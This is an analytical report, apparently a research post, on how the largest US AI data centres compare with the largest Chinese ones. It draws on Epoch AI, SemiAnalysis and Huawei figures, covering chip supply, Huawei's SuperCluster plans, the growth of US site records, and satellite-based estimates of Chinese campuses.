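Here each B200 processor counts as one GB200 chip. Nesov expected OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 of these chips in 2026, so the Chinese system, which would use about 2.5 gigawatts, would have 70–88% of the site's computing capacity. Nesov concluded that there was in principle some potential for parity between the leading American and Chinese AI companies in late 2026. Before CloudMatrix, Nesov had not thought this technically feasible so soon.

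The conclusion depended on three conditions. Someone would have to pay for the system, and at $8.2 million per CloudMatrix the hardware alone would cost about $23 billion. Every 910C would have to go into it, though Nesov thought Huawei was much more likely to sell the chips piecemeal. The system would also have to work, and nobody knew how reliable the hardware would be in a giant training run. The estimate covered only 2026. Companies would then begin installing Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, while China had no assured source of more chips. In one comment Nesov saw potential for China to make millions more chips without TSMC, but in another he pointed out that Chinese factories still produced too many defective dies to expand production of large AI chips.

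In this discussion, one reader objected that the compute forecast for *AI 2027* ignored Chinese chip production. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the forecast did include it, and that CloudMatrix would not change the result because it was only about half as cost-efficient as the hardware available to American companies. The member was less confident about the 2030s, as the group was in its follow-up post, and saw a very serious chance that China would overtake the United States by then. This was partly because China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips.

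Another participant thought developers could work around defective chips, and considered what would happen if China's production of computing power grew fivefold a year while America's grew 1.5-fold every four months. The American rate is about 3.4-fold a year, so China would erase a fivefold American lead in about four years. The participant admitted that the assumption was flawed. At that American rate, China would fall further behind if its production only doubled or tripled every year.

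### How many chips Huawei could make

In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They considered the widely reported figure of 200,000 far too low. They expected the stock of dies from TSMC to run out within nine months, but thought dies would soon stop being the main obstacle because SMIC could make more than a million by devoting a small share of its advanced production to them.

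The bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Chinese companies had obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between when the United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stock to run out by the end of 2025. CXMT, China's main HBM maker, would produce only about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs.

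Huawei's output in 2026 fell between these two figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100e, about four times the maximum capacity of 300,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues had assumed that Huawei would use only Chinese HBM and smuggle none. They considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are probably a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory and is meant for the early stage of inference, and about 430,000 more are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The prediction that production would fall in 2026 was wrong, but the chips best suited to training remained scarce.

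### Huawei's announced clusters

Huawei's own plans provide the clearest forecast of a Chinese system's size. In a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), Huawei's rotating chairman, announced two successors to CloudMatrix. Huawei calls each tightly connected group a SuperPoD and a collection of them a SuperCluster:

| System | Chips per SuperPoD | Chips per SuperCluster | 8-bit petaflops per SuperCluster | Planned date |
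|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 | Over 520,000 | 524,000 | Late 2026 |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 | Over 1 million | 2 million | Late 2027 |

Eric Xu compared the Atlas 950 SuperCluster with xAI's Colossus, which he described as the world's largest cluster at the time. He said the SuperCluster would have 2.5 times as many processors and 1.3 times as much computing power, and would "unequivocally be the world's most powerful computing cluster". But he was comparing a product due in late 2026 with an American cluster that already existed in September 2025. The SuperCluster's planned capacity is about 265,000 H100e, less than a fifth of what Colossus 2 had by the time the SuperCluster was due.

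The strategy also needs more and more chips. CloudMatrix had 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's rack and 1.7 times the computing power. By Huawei's figures, an Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 56.8 times as many processors as the system Nvidia planned for late 2026, but only 6.7 times the computing power. Connecting thousands of chips is also harder than connecting hundreds. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot give all 8,192 chips full-speed access to one another. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 and eight pods in a SuperPoD, so data sent between distant chips may have to pass through congested links. Developers can avoid much of this congestion by keeping the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well the system performs.

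Huawei argues that its design still has an advantage over Nvidia's, which uses different connections inside and outside the rack. Converting data from one to the other takes at least a microsecond, according to Liao, whereas Huawei uses the same protocol throughout and needs about 150 nanoseconds. Eric Xu put the top speed of Huawei's links between racks at 800 gigabytes a second, four times Nvidia's by his count. These figures describe data transfer and don't show how fast a cluster can train a model.

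On September 17, 2026, Huawei (2026) announced that it was already deploying an Atlas 950 SuperCluster with 256,000 cards, about half the size in the original plan. Testing was still under way, according to Huawei's account of that day's roundtable. At full capacity the cluster would have about 129,000 H100e. Liao said the size was based mainly on training needs, because Chinese developers were planning models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and a cluster of this size had roughly enough memory for them.

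Chip supply may also have mattered. The Atlas 950 uses the 950DT, the training version of the Ascend 950, and Eric Xu did not expect large deliveries until the end of 2026 or early 2027. When asked how Huawei would persuade developers to train on its chips, he replied that the important question might be how many it could supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in all of 2026. This cluster alone would need 80% of them, and the original SuperCluster would need more than the year's production.

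According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), Huawei has moved the planned launch of the first Ascend 960 version from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. An earlier launch would not by itself provide a million chips. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its entire output in 2028 would be about one million H100e, roughly the capacity of a single Atlas 960 SuperCluster.

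### Jensen Huang's statements

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, was the best-known person to describe China as close behind. In April 2025 he told reporters in Washington, "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." King and Hordern (2025), in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*, report that Huang singled out Huawei as a formidable rival and asked the government to change its export rules. Later that year he said it would be foolish to underestimate Huawei, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang Warns It Would Be “Foolish” to Underestimate Huawei’s Rapid Rise in the AI Industry*.

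Huang knows the industry well, but Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts exports, and Huawei's strength is one of the main arguments for allowing exports. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more modest. He told state media in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were one generation behind Nvidia's and that the company was finding workarounds, as Fortune (2025) reported. Both men were talking about technology, and neither gave a size or date for a Chinese site.

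### Implied sizes of the largest Chinese site

The numerical forecasts can be converted into H100e, using 0.76 for each 910C and Huawei's stated 8-bit performance for the newer systems. For the forecasts of national supply, the result depends on how many of the chips go to one site:

| Forecast | Date | All chips at one site (H100e) | A quarter at one site (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | Late 2026 | 840,000 | 210,000 |
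| SemiAnalysis, Chinese HBM only | End of 2026 | 190,000–230,000 | 50,000–60,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, unlimited HBM | End of 2026 | 3.8 million | 950,000 |
| Huawei, Atlas 950 SuperCluster | Late 2026 | 265,000 | — |
| Huawei, Atlas 960 SuperCluster | Late 2027 | 1 million | — |

The SemiAnalysis rows include only chips made in 2026, so a site could be larger if its owner already had other chips. The gap ratio between Colossus 2, at 1,475,000 H100e, and Nesov's system would be 1.8 if the system contained every chip and 7 if it contained a quarter of them. China could come close without concentrating most of its supply at one site only if it had unlimited HBM.

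Even if Huawei delivered its Atlas 950 and Atlas 960 SuperClusters on time and customers installed them at full size, the largest American site would still have about five times the capacity of the largest Chinese one. The Atlas 950 would put the ratio at 5.6. If the American record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 4.8 million H100e in late 2027, nearly five times the capacity of the planned Atlas 960.

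## How large the biggest US sites became

Epoch AI estimates that the largest American site had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026, nearly 15 times as much. xAI's Colossus 2 passed one million H100e in June 2026, a year earlier than Pilz and colleagues had projected. Most of the big sites reached their expected size late, some by more than a year, but the record kept rising because American companies were building several giant sites at once, so one could become the largest while another still lacked power or equipment.

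### The record since September 2024

xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, construction began in late April 2024 and the site had 100,000 H100e by September 2. That took the record from a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had about 80,000. By February 2025 Colossus 1 held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which have more memory than H100s but the same arithmetic speed. The record then passed between Amazon, Microsoft and xAI:

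| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | 398 MW |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 388,000 | 321 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 471,000 | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 686,000 | 910 MW |
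| June 14, 2026 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

The table differs from the series that Epoch AI published in June 2026. In that version, Fairwater Atlanta had 370,000 H100e in October 2025, and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio set the record twice, with 490,000 in February 2026 and 760,000 in late May. In the later timeline in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the site had only 419,000 from January until the end of August, so it never held the record.

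Such revisions are normal for these estimates. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its capacity figure to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and its opening date to be within three months, about 80% of the time. Fairwater Atlanta may therefore never have held its one-day lead in June 2026. New Carlisle's size in 2025 is more certain than its opening date. Epoch AI inferred the June date from how long the roofs had been finished, but the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed in October that about 500,000 chips were running there.

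The estimate for Colossus 2 in June 2026 is better supported than most, because SpaceX listed the chips in its filing to go public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the filing to three stages of construction: 110,000 GB200 processors by October 2025, 110,000 newer GB300s by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more GB300s by mid-June. At about 2.5 H100e each, those 440,000 processors make 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI raised its figure to 1,475,000 in the last days of November, though some of the new chips may have been running earlier.

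Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of seven months by fitting a line to ten records between August 2024 and May 2026, which rose 3.3-fold a year. To test the effect of data errors, Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates at random 1,000 times. Most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or one doubling every ten months to one every five. The fit includes the two Prometheus records that later disappeared and leaves out Colossus 2, but the doubling time in the newer data is almost the same. Growth from 100,000 to 1,475,000 H100e in just under 27 months is 3.9 doublings, or one every 6.9 months.

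### Why the most power did not mean the most computing

In early November 2026 New Carlisle had the most operating IT power but was only third by computing capacity, because its chips do less computing per megawatt:

| Site (early November 2026) | Main chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
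| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia B200 | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 810 |

Amazon fills New Carlisle with its own Trainium2 chips. The figures in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* imply that each chip needs about 0.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and provides a little over 0.6 H100e. At Abilene, each building has 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which each need about 2.1 kilowatts and provide 2.5 H100e. So a Blackwell chip uses about two and a half times as much power as a Trainium2 but does four times as much arithmetic. Per megawatt, Trainium2 performs about as well as the H100 generation in Colossus 1.

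The same difference explains how Fairwater Atlanta could take the computing record in October 2025 with less power than New Carlisle. By the end of November 2026, the expansion of Colossus 2 had again put one site first in both rankings. Amazon's next buildings at New Carlisle should narrow the difference in efficiency. Epoch AI assumes they will use the newer Trainium3, which would provide about 1,050 H100e per megawatt.

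### Promised dates and actual openings

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast the month in which each of five sites would pass one gigawatt of total facility power. Later estimates give IT power, which has to be scaled up to compare with those forecasts. Epoch AI's default is to multiply by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for other operators. With those factors, and with the 147 MW per building that Epoch AI had worked out for Abilene, the forecasts compare with the results as follows:

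| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | Total power in that month | When it passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 750 MW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 330 MW | April–June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 390 MW | Not reached; 760 MW since June 2026 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 440 MW | About July 2027 (projected) |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 590 MW | November 2026 |

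None of the five sites met its forecast date. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene were two to four months late, and Prometheus is likely to be more than a year late. Epoch AI had based these forecasts on permits and satellite images, not just on company promises.

In *xAI's Colossus 2*, published in September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data center in the world. When Musk prematurely announced in January 2026 that the site had reached a gigawatt, xAI was advertising 550,000 Blackwell chips, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimates that 110,000 were running that month, on 239 MW of IT power. The site was visibly unfinished from above, with one large array of cooling fans almost complete and two more under construction.

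The site had 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW in mid-June. It passed a gigawatt of IT power only in November, about ten months after Musk's announcement, when its capacity was equivalent to roughly 580,000 of the same chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle was the first site to pass a gigawatt of total power, in March, and of IT power, in October. But Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle only fourth, so the order depends on which estimates are used.

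xAI built Colossus 2 very quickly. Land clearing began in February 2025, and the site had more than a million H100e less than 16 months later. xAI avoided the wait for a large grid connection by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where Epoch AI thinks it may have expected faster approval. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits. The state regulator confirmed 46 temporary turbines, and the energy data company Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

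OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site consists of eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. Only four were operating in July 2026, the month Epoch AI had expected the site to pass a gigawatt. Finished walls and cooling did not mean that a building was operating. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the third and fourth buildings looked complete from outside in late March, but Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote a month later that only the first two buildings, with 200 MW, were operational. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW.

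The full 824 MW is less certain. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, and Epoch AI estimated November 1 based on how long an earlier building took to go from a similar stage to operation. If that estimate is right, the site has 400,000 Blackwell chips, the lower end of what Nesov had expected for 2026.

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand the campus to 2.1 GW, deciding to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's part to hold 1.5 million H100e by November 2027. The two parts count as separate sites because their chips will have different owners. Together they would hold about 2.5 million H100e.

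**Meta Prometheus.** Redact's *Full list of known and upcoming Facebook datacenters as of May 2026* (2026) repeats the usual description of Prometheus, that it would be the world's first gigawatt-scale data center when it came online in 2026. Meta saved time by housing many of the chips in weatherproof tents, but it had to wait for gas-fired power plants. By the end of August 2026, 12 tents in the northern part of the campus looked finished but had no power. In the south, infrared drone video showed heat rising from the roof vents of four of the six tents. The nearby power plant was running at about 69% of its capacity, which fits four tents in use.

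At that point Prometheus had 536,000 H100e and 471 MW of IT power. Two gas plants were due to be fully running by the end of November, and Epoch AI's latest ranking gives the site 770,000 H100e and 676 MW. Six of the finished tents depend on a third plant, which is scheduled for the third quarter of 2028 and would bring the site to 1,022 MW, so those tents could stand empty for almost two years. People who expected China to keep pace had predicted this kind of delay at American sites, but the overall record still rose.

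**Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin.** When Microsoft presented this site in September 2025, Tom's Hardware repeated the company's claim in the headline *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. Epoch AI expected the first phase to open in March 2026, and Microsoft announced that it was operational on April 16. It had 369 MW of power and 446,000 H100e of computing capacity, about two-thirds of New Carlisle's computing capacity at the time.

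The later phases slipped much further because Microsoft changed the plan. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that by May 2026 workers had regraded the land northwest of the first two buildings for a new layout with nine more. Epoch AI assumes construction will take two years from then, which moves completion from September 2027 to May 2028. The second building should open in February 2027.

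Fairwater Atlanta is complete at its planned size. Its third and fourth buildings opened in June 2026 and gave it 769,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Microsoft designed its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites as parts of one network, so it had less need to make either as large as possible. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company spread the network over several regions to get enough power, with about 700 miles between the two sites.

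### The expected pause in 2027

In June 2026 Epoch AI predicted that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. This is because of the construction schedules of its closest rivals. Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta have no further buildings planned under their present owners. New Carlisle's next 14 buildings were still at the foundation stage in May 2026 and should open around March 2028. Prometheus is likely to stay below a million H100e until mid-2028. A third building at Colossus 2 itself should raise its capacity to about 1.8 million H100e in early 2027.

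Larger sites are due from late 2027:

| Site | Owner or main user | Expected date | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google | October 2027 | — | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not known | November 2027 | — | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 1,632 MW | 3.7 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | March 2028 | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | May 2028 | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million |
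| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 2028 | 1,750 MW | — |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | OpenAI | Late 2028 | — | 4.2 million |

The figures for Goodnight, Cedar Rapids and Hyperion date from June 2026, and at least one of these projects seems to be behind schedule. In June, Epoch AI expected Cedar Rapids, which the data center developer QTS is building in Iowa, to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November. Two weeks after that date, it was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 769,000 H100e.

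The planned sizes also depend on chips that are not yet in use. Fairwater Wisconsin would have 1.8 times as much power as Colossus 2 had in November 2026 but three times as much computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that the site's last nine buildings will provide about 2,400 H100e per megawatt, twice what Blackwell chips provide. If Nvidia's next generations of chips arrive late or Microsoft fills the buildings with older ones, the site will have considerably less computing capacity than planned, even if it opens on time.

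Epoch AI describes the openings of late 2027 and early 2028 as a return to the trend, but the record size would still be somewhat below it. If the record doubled every seven months from the November 2026 figure, it would reach about 4 million H100e in October 2027, twice the planned size of Goodnight, and 5.3 million in January 2028, compared with 3.7 million for Hyperion.

SpaceX might prevent the pause. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reported in early November that Colossus 2 was on course to add nearly 2 GW in less than a year. It gave construction times of about five months for one new building in Memphis and four for another just over the state line in Mississippi. On December 6 Musk wrote that the site's IT power would double within about 30 days (TMTPost, *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*). Doubling would bring the site to about 2.5 GW and,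 with the same mix of chips, nearly 3 million H100e in January 2027.

Musk says a new high-voltage link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional utility, will supply almost a gigawatt of the power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found that the TVA had confirmed neither the amount nor a date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Musk's January 2026 announcement was about ten months ahead of the site's IT power. A similar delay this time would put the doubling in about November 2027, which is also when Epoch AI expects the pause to end.

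SpaceX has asked for up to 6 GW for another campus, Colossus 3, in Cochise County, Arizona. The campus was still a proposal in late November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), the state's attorney general had asked the county to postpone a vote planned for December 9.

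## The largest Chinese sites seen in satellite images

The largest Chinese site that Epoch AI has found is VNET's campus in Ulanqab, with about 123,000 H100e. xAI's first Colossus site, launched in August 2024, was almost as large by early September. Epoch AI has also examined two Huawei sites and one Alibaba site. Its analysts usually had to infer which chips were inside. In Alibaba's case, a new assumption about the chips cut the estimate by three-quarters.

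| Site | Chip owner | Assumed chips | IT power | H100e | Projected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Possibly ByteDance | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 388,000 (late 2027) |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 141,000 (early 2028) |
| Huawei Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei | — | — | Similar to Horinger or slightly more | — |
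| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | No growth expected |

The order of the first three is uncertain. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026) gives wider error margins for sites that have never held the world record. About 80% of the time, the capacity figure for such a site should be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, and its opening date should be within six months. Ulanqab's capacity range is therefore 82,000 to 185,000 H100e, so Horinger could easily be larger.

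### VNET Bayin Ulanqab

VNET is a data center landlord, so the chips on its campus probably belong to a tenant. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but labels this speculative. ByteDance would be a natural candidate, since Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate for SemiAnalysis that it occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. VNET and another landlord, GDS, together won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. Even if ByteDance is the tenant, much of its capacity is probably elsewhere.

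Workers began clearing the land in March 2024. By February 2025 five buildings were under construction, with chillers in place but no finished roofs. The first building opened in July 2025 with about 21,000 H100e. Two more raised the total to 94,000 in November, and a fourth brought the site to 123,000 H100e and 221 MW in December.

Epoch AI estimated when each building began operating by using satellite images to work out when it was structurally complete, then adding three months for installing the servers. Three months can be far too short. Huawei's building at Horinger, for example, sat idle for a long time after it was built.

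It is also uncertain which chips the campus uses. If they are all 910Cs, as Epoch AI assumes, the campus has about 162,000 of them. If there were four months between sale and use, the owner must have bought them by about August 2025. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, or about 435,000 by the end of August if shipments were even. This campus would therefore have taken more than a third of the supply. A customer as big as ByteDance might have bought that many, but the buildings may instead have filled up later or may contain other chips.

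However, the estimate could be out of date. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image is from May 6, 2026, when a fifth building had all its chillers and needed only a roof. Earlier buildings' schedules suggested it would open by the end of the year. The five buildings still to open would average about 53,000 H100e each, so opening the fifth could bring the site to around 176,000 H100e by the end of 2026.

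Epoch AI expects all nine buildings to be running in late 2027 or early 2028, with 700 MW and 388,000 H100e. The eastern buildings each took about a year from land clearing to operation, but the western ones are on course to take two. Chips could be a bigger obstacle than construction. The projection assumes the same computing capacity per megawatt as today, so it implies about 350,000 more 910Cs. That is roughly 80% of the 430,000 or so that Epoch AI thinks Huawei will make in 2026.

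### How Epoch AI estimated Huawei Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near the regional capital Hohhot, is the best-documented Chinese site. Workers began clearing land for its three zones (West, South and North) in October 2023. Huawei probably serves many kinds of customers there, but its documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large AI models, which suggests that much of the campus is for AI.

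The buildings are almost identical three-story blocks, but their cooling equipment indicates which ones hold AI chips. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. Buildings in the South zone had many more cooling units. The equipment in both places had been the same for at least six months, so the North zone did not have fewer units simply because a delivery was pending. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out.

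That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. From the type, size and number of their cooling units, Cottier and Bye estimated that they could support 286 MW of IT power. But not every rack is in use. Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of each building by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus:

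286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 216 MW

Satellite images showed signs that three buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above the first building's cooling towers, and others showed colored "ghosts" around the fans of all three. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so only a turning fan leaves these traces. The fourth building showed no such signs. A local government notice from September 2026 implied that it was complete but not yet in operation, and Epoch AI expects it to open in late December. Subtracting its 46 MW leaves 170 MW.

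| Date | Building | Evidence | Total IT power | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 (West) | Moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 (South) | Moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 (South) | Moving fans | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | 2 (West) | Estimate from official notice | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | 6 (South) | Estimate from construction times | 351 MW | 141,000 |

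Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to decide which chips filled the racks, again assuming four months from sale to use. For the first building this gave a mixture of 910Cs and older 910Bs, and for the others only 910Cs. The three operating buildings came to about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e per 910C (the match with the rack occupancy rate is a coincidence), the newer chips provide:

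105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

The 910Bs add only a little, for a total of about 81,000.

Huawei's total sales provide a rough check. It had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. That share is plausible for Huawei's own flagship site, and easier to believe than Ulanqab having a third of the supply. The check is not fully independent, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales estimates to choose the chips.

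The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, partly because the occupancy rate describes the whole development zone rather than Huawei's AI buildings. If those buildings were full, the same method would give about 107,000 H100e. If the Ulanqab estimate assumes full racks, applying the 76% occupancy rate there would reduce it to about 93,000 H100e, not far above the Horinger estimate.

Building 6, the next at the site, can reportedly hold 100,000 chips and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes the training version, the 950DT, with each chip equal to only about 0.5 H100e. With 76% of the racks in use, the building would increase the site's power by 62% but its computing capacity by only 36%. If VNET had to fill its remaining buildings at Ulanqab with the same chips, that campus would reach about 250,000 H100e instead of 388,000.

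Epoch AI averaged two estimates to get its opening date of February 2028. One is based on earlier buildings at Horinger, which took roughly two years from the start of the shell to full operation. The other uses the 550 days Epoch AI estimates for a similar building at Wuhu. Everlyn and colleagues report that China routinely delivers 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, but Huawei's AI buildings have been slower. A separate report suggests that an unconfirmed second phase could eventually bring Horinger to as many as 50 buildings.

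### Huawei Wuhu

Wuhu is a city in eastern China, much closer to Shanghai than the Inner Mongolia sites are. Huawei opened a cloud data center there on June 14, 2024, according to Moomoo's *Huawei Cloud's national storage and computing network hub node*. Of the sites they reviewed, Cottier and Bye say only Wuhu and Ulanqab are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which implies 81,000 H100e or a little more at each.

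Some press reports about Wuhu describe something much larger than Huawei's site. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* refers to a "mega-cluster" in which 15 companies, including Huawei, have built data centers at a total cost of $37 billion. That figure covers many separate sites, so it is of little use for estimating the size of Huawei's.

In September 2026 Huawei also used Wuhu to present a four-level data center design that stacks cooling, computing and power equipment vertically. ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* (2026) reports that Huawei intends it for clusters of more than 100,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 910Cs would have 76,000 H100e, close to the current estimate for Horinger, but the same number of 950DTs would provide only about 50,000.

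### Why the estimate for Alibaba Zhangbei fell

Zhangbei County, northwest of Beijing, has plenty of wind and solar power, and the national "Eastern Data, Western Compute" program encourages companies to build data centers there. RCR Wireless (2025) described Alibaba's site in the county as a crucial part of its cloud division's AI research. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the site at about 130,000 H100e, which would put it slightly ahead of Ulanqab, but by mid-July the estimate had dropped to 32,000.

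An older version of Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts the computing capacity of the first three buildings at 66,000 H100e as of December 2025, while the July version puts it at 16,000. Both versions give the same date, power (85 MW) and cost. Only the estimate of computing capacity per megawatt changed, from about 780 H100e to 190.

The July figure assumes that Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20. Globaia, a website that republishes the database, lists 213,211 of them. At 0.15 H100e each, they provide just under 32,000. The older figure of 780 H100e per megawatt is close to what H100s deliver, so Epoch AI had evidently assumed chips about as efficient as the H100. Applying the efficiency of different chips to the same power shows how much depends on this choice:

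| Chips | H100e per MW | Zhangbei (169 MW) | Ulanqab (221 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 190 | 32,000 | 42,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 560 | 94,000 | 123,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 720 | 122,000 | 159,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,210 | 204,000 | 267,000 |

These figures use the ratios in Epoch AI's estimates for Zhangbei, Ulanqab, the original Colossus and Fairwater Atlanta. Miscounting cooling units would rarely change a result by more than a factor of 1.4, but assuming the wrong chip could change it by a factor of six.

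The H20 is a reasonable guess, since Zhangbei would need only 14% of the H20s that Chinese customers bought. The dates fit less well, because Epoch AI thinks the first three buildings were running in September 2025 and the other three in January 2026, well after H20 sales stopped in April 2025. If Alibaba used H20s in the last three, it must have stored them for about nine months or moved them from another site.

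Smuggling makes the type of chip harder to guess. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing capacity. Owners have reason not to disclose smuggled chips, and satellite images cannot show them. No specific evidence places such chips at Zhangbei, but smuggling is one reason to treat any estimate based on official sales with caution.

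Even the operating dates at Zhangbei are tentative. In December 2025, some chillers on the fourth and fifth buildings had snow in their fan openings. Warm air would have melted it, so those units were probably off. Epoch AI assumed the buildings would be ready in early January, but it has no later high-resolution image to confirm this.

### What the search could have missed

Cottier and Bye say they searched broadly across China's major data center hubs, then reviewed several leading candidates in detail. But Epoch AI has been studying American sites for longer. Its satellite database began in 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. In September 2026, only three of its 86 sites were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this small number to the limits of what open sources can verify.

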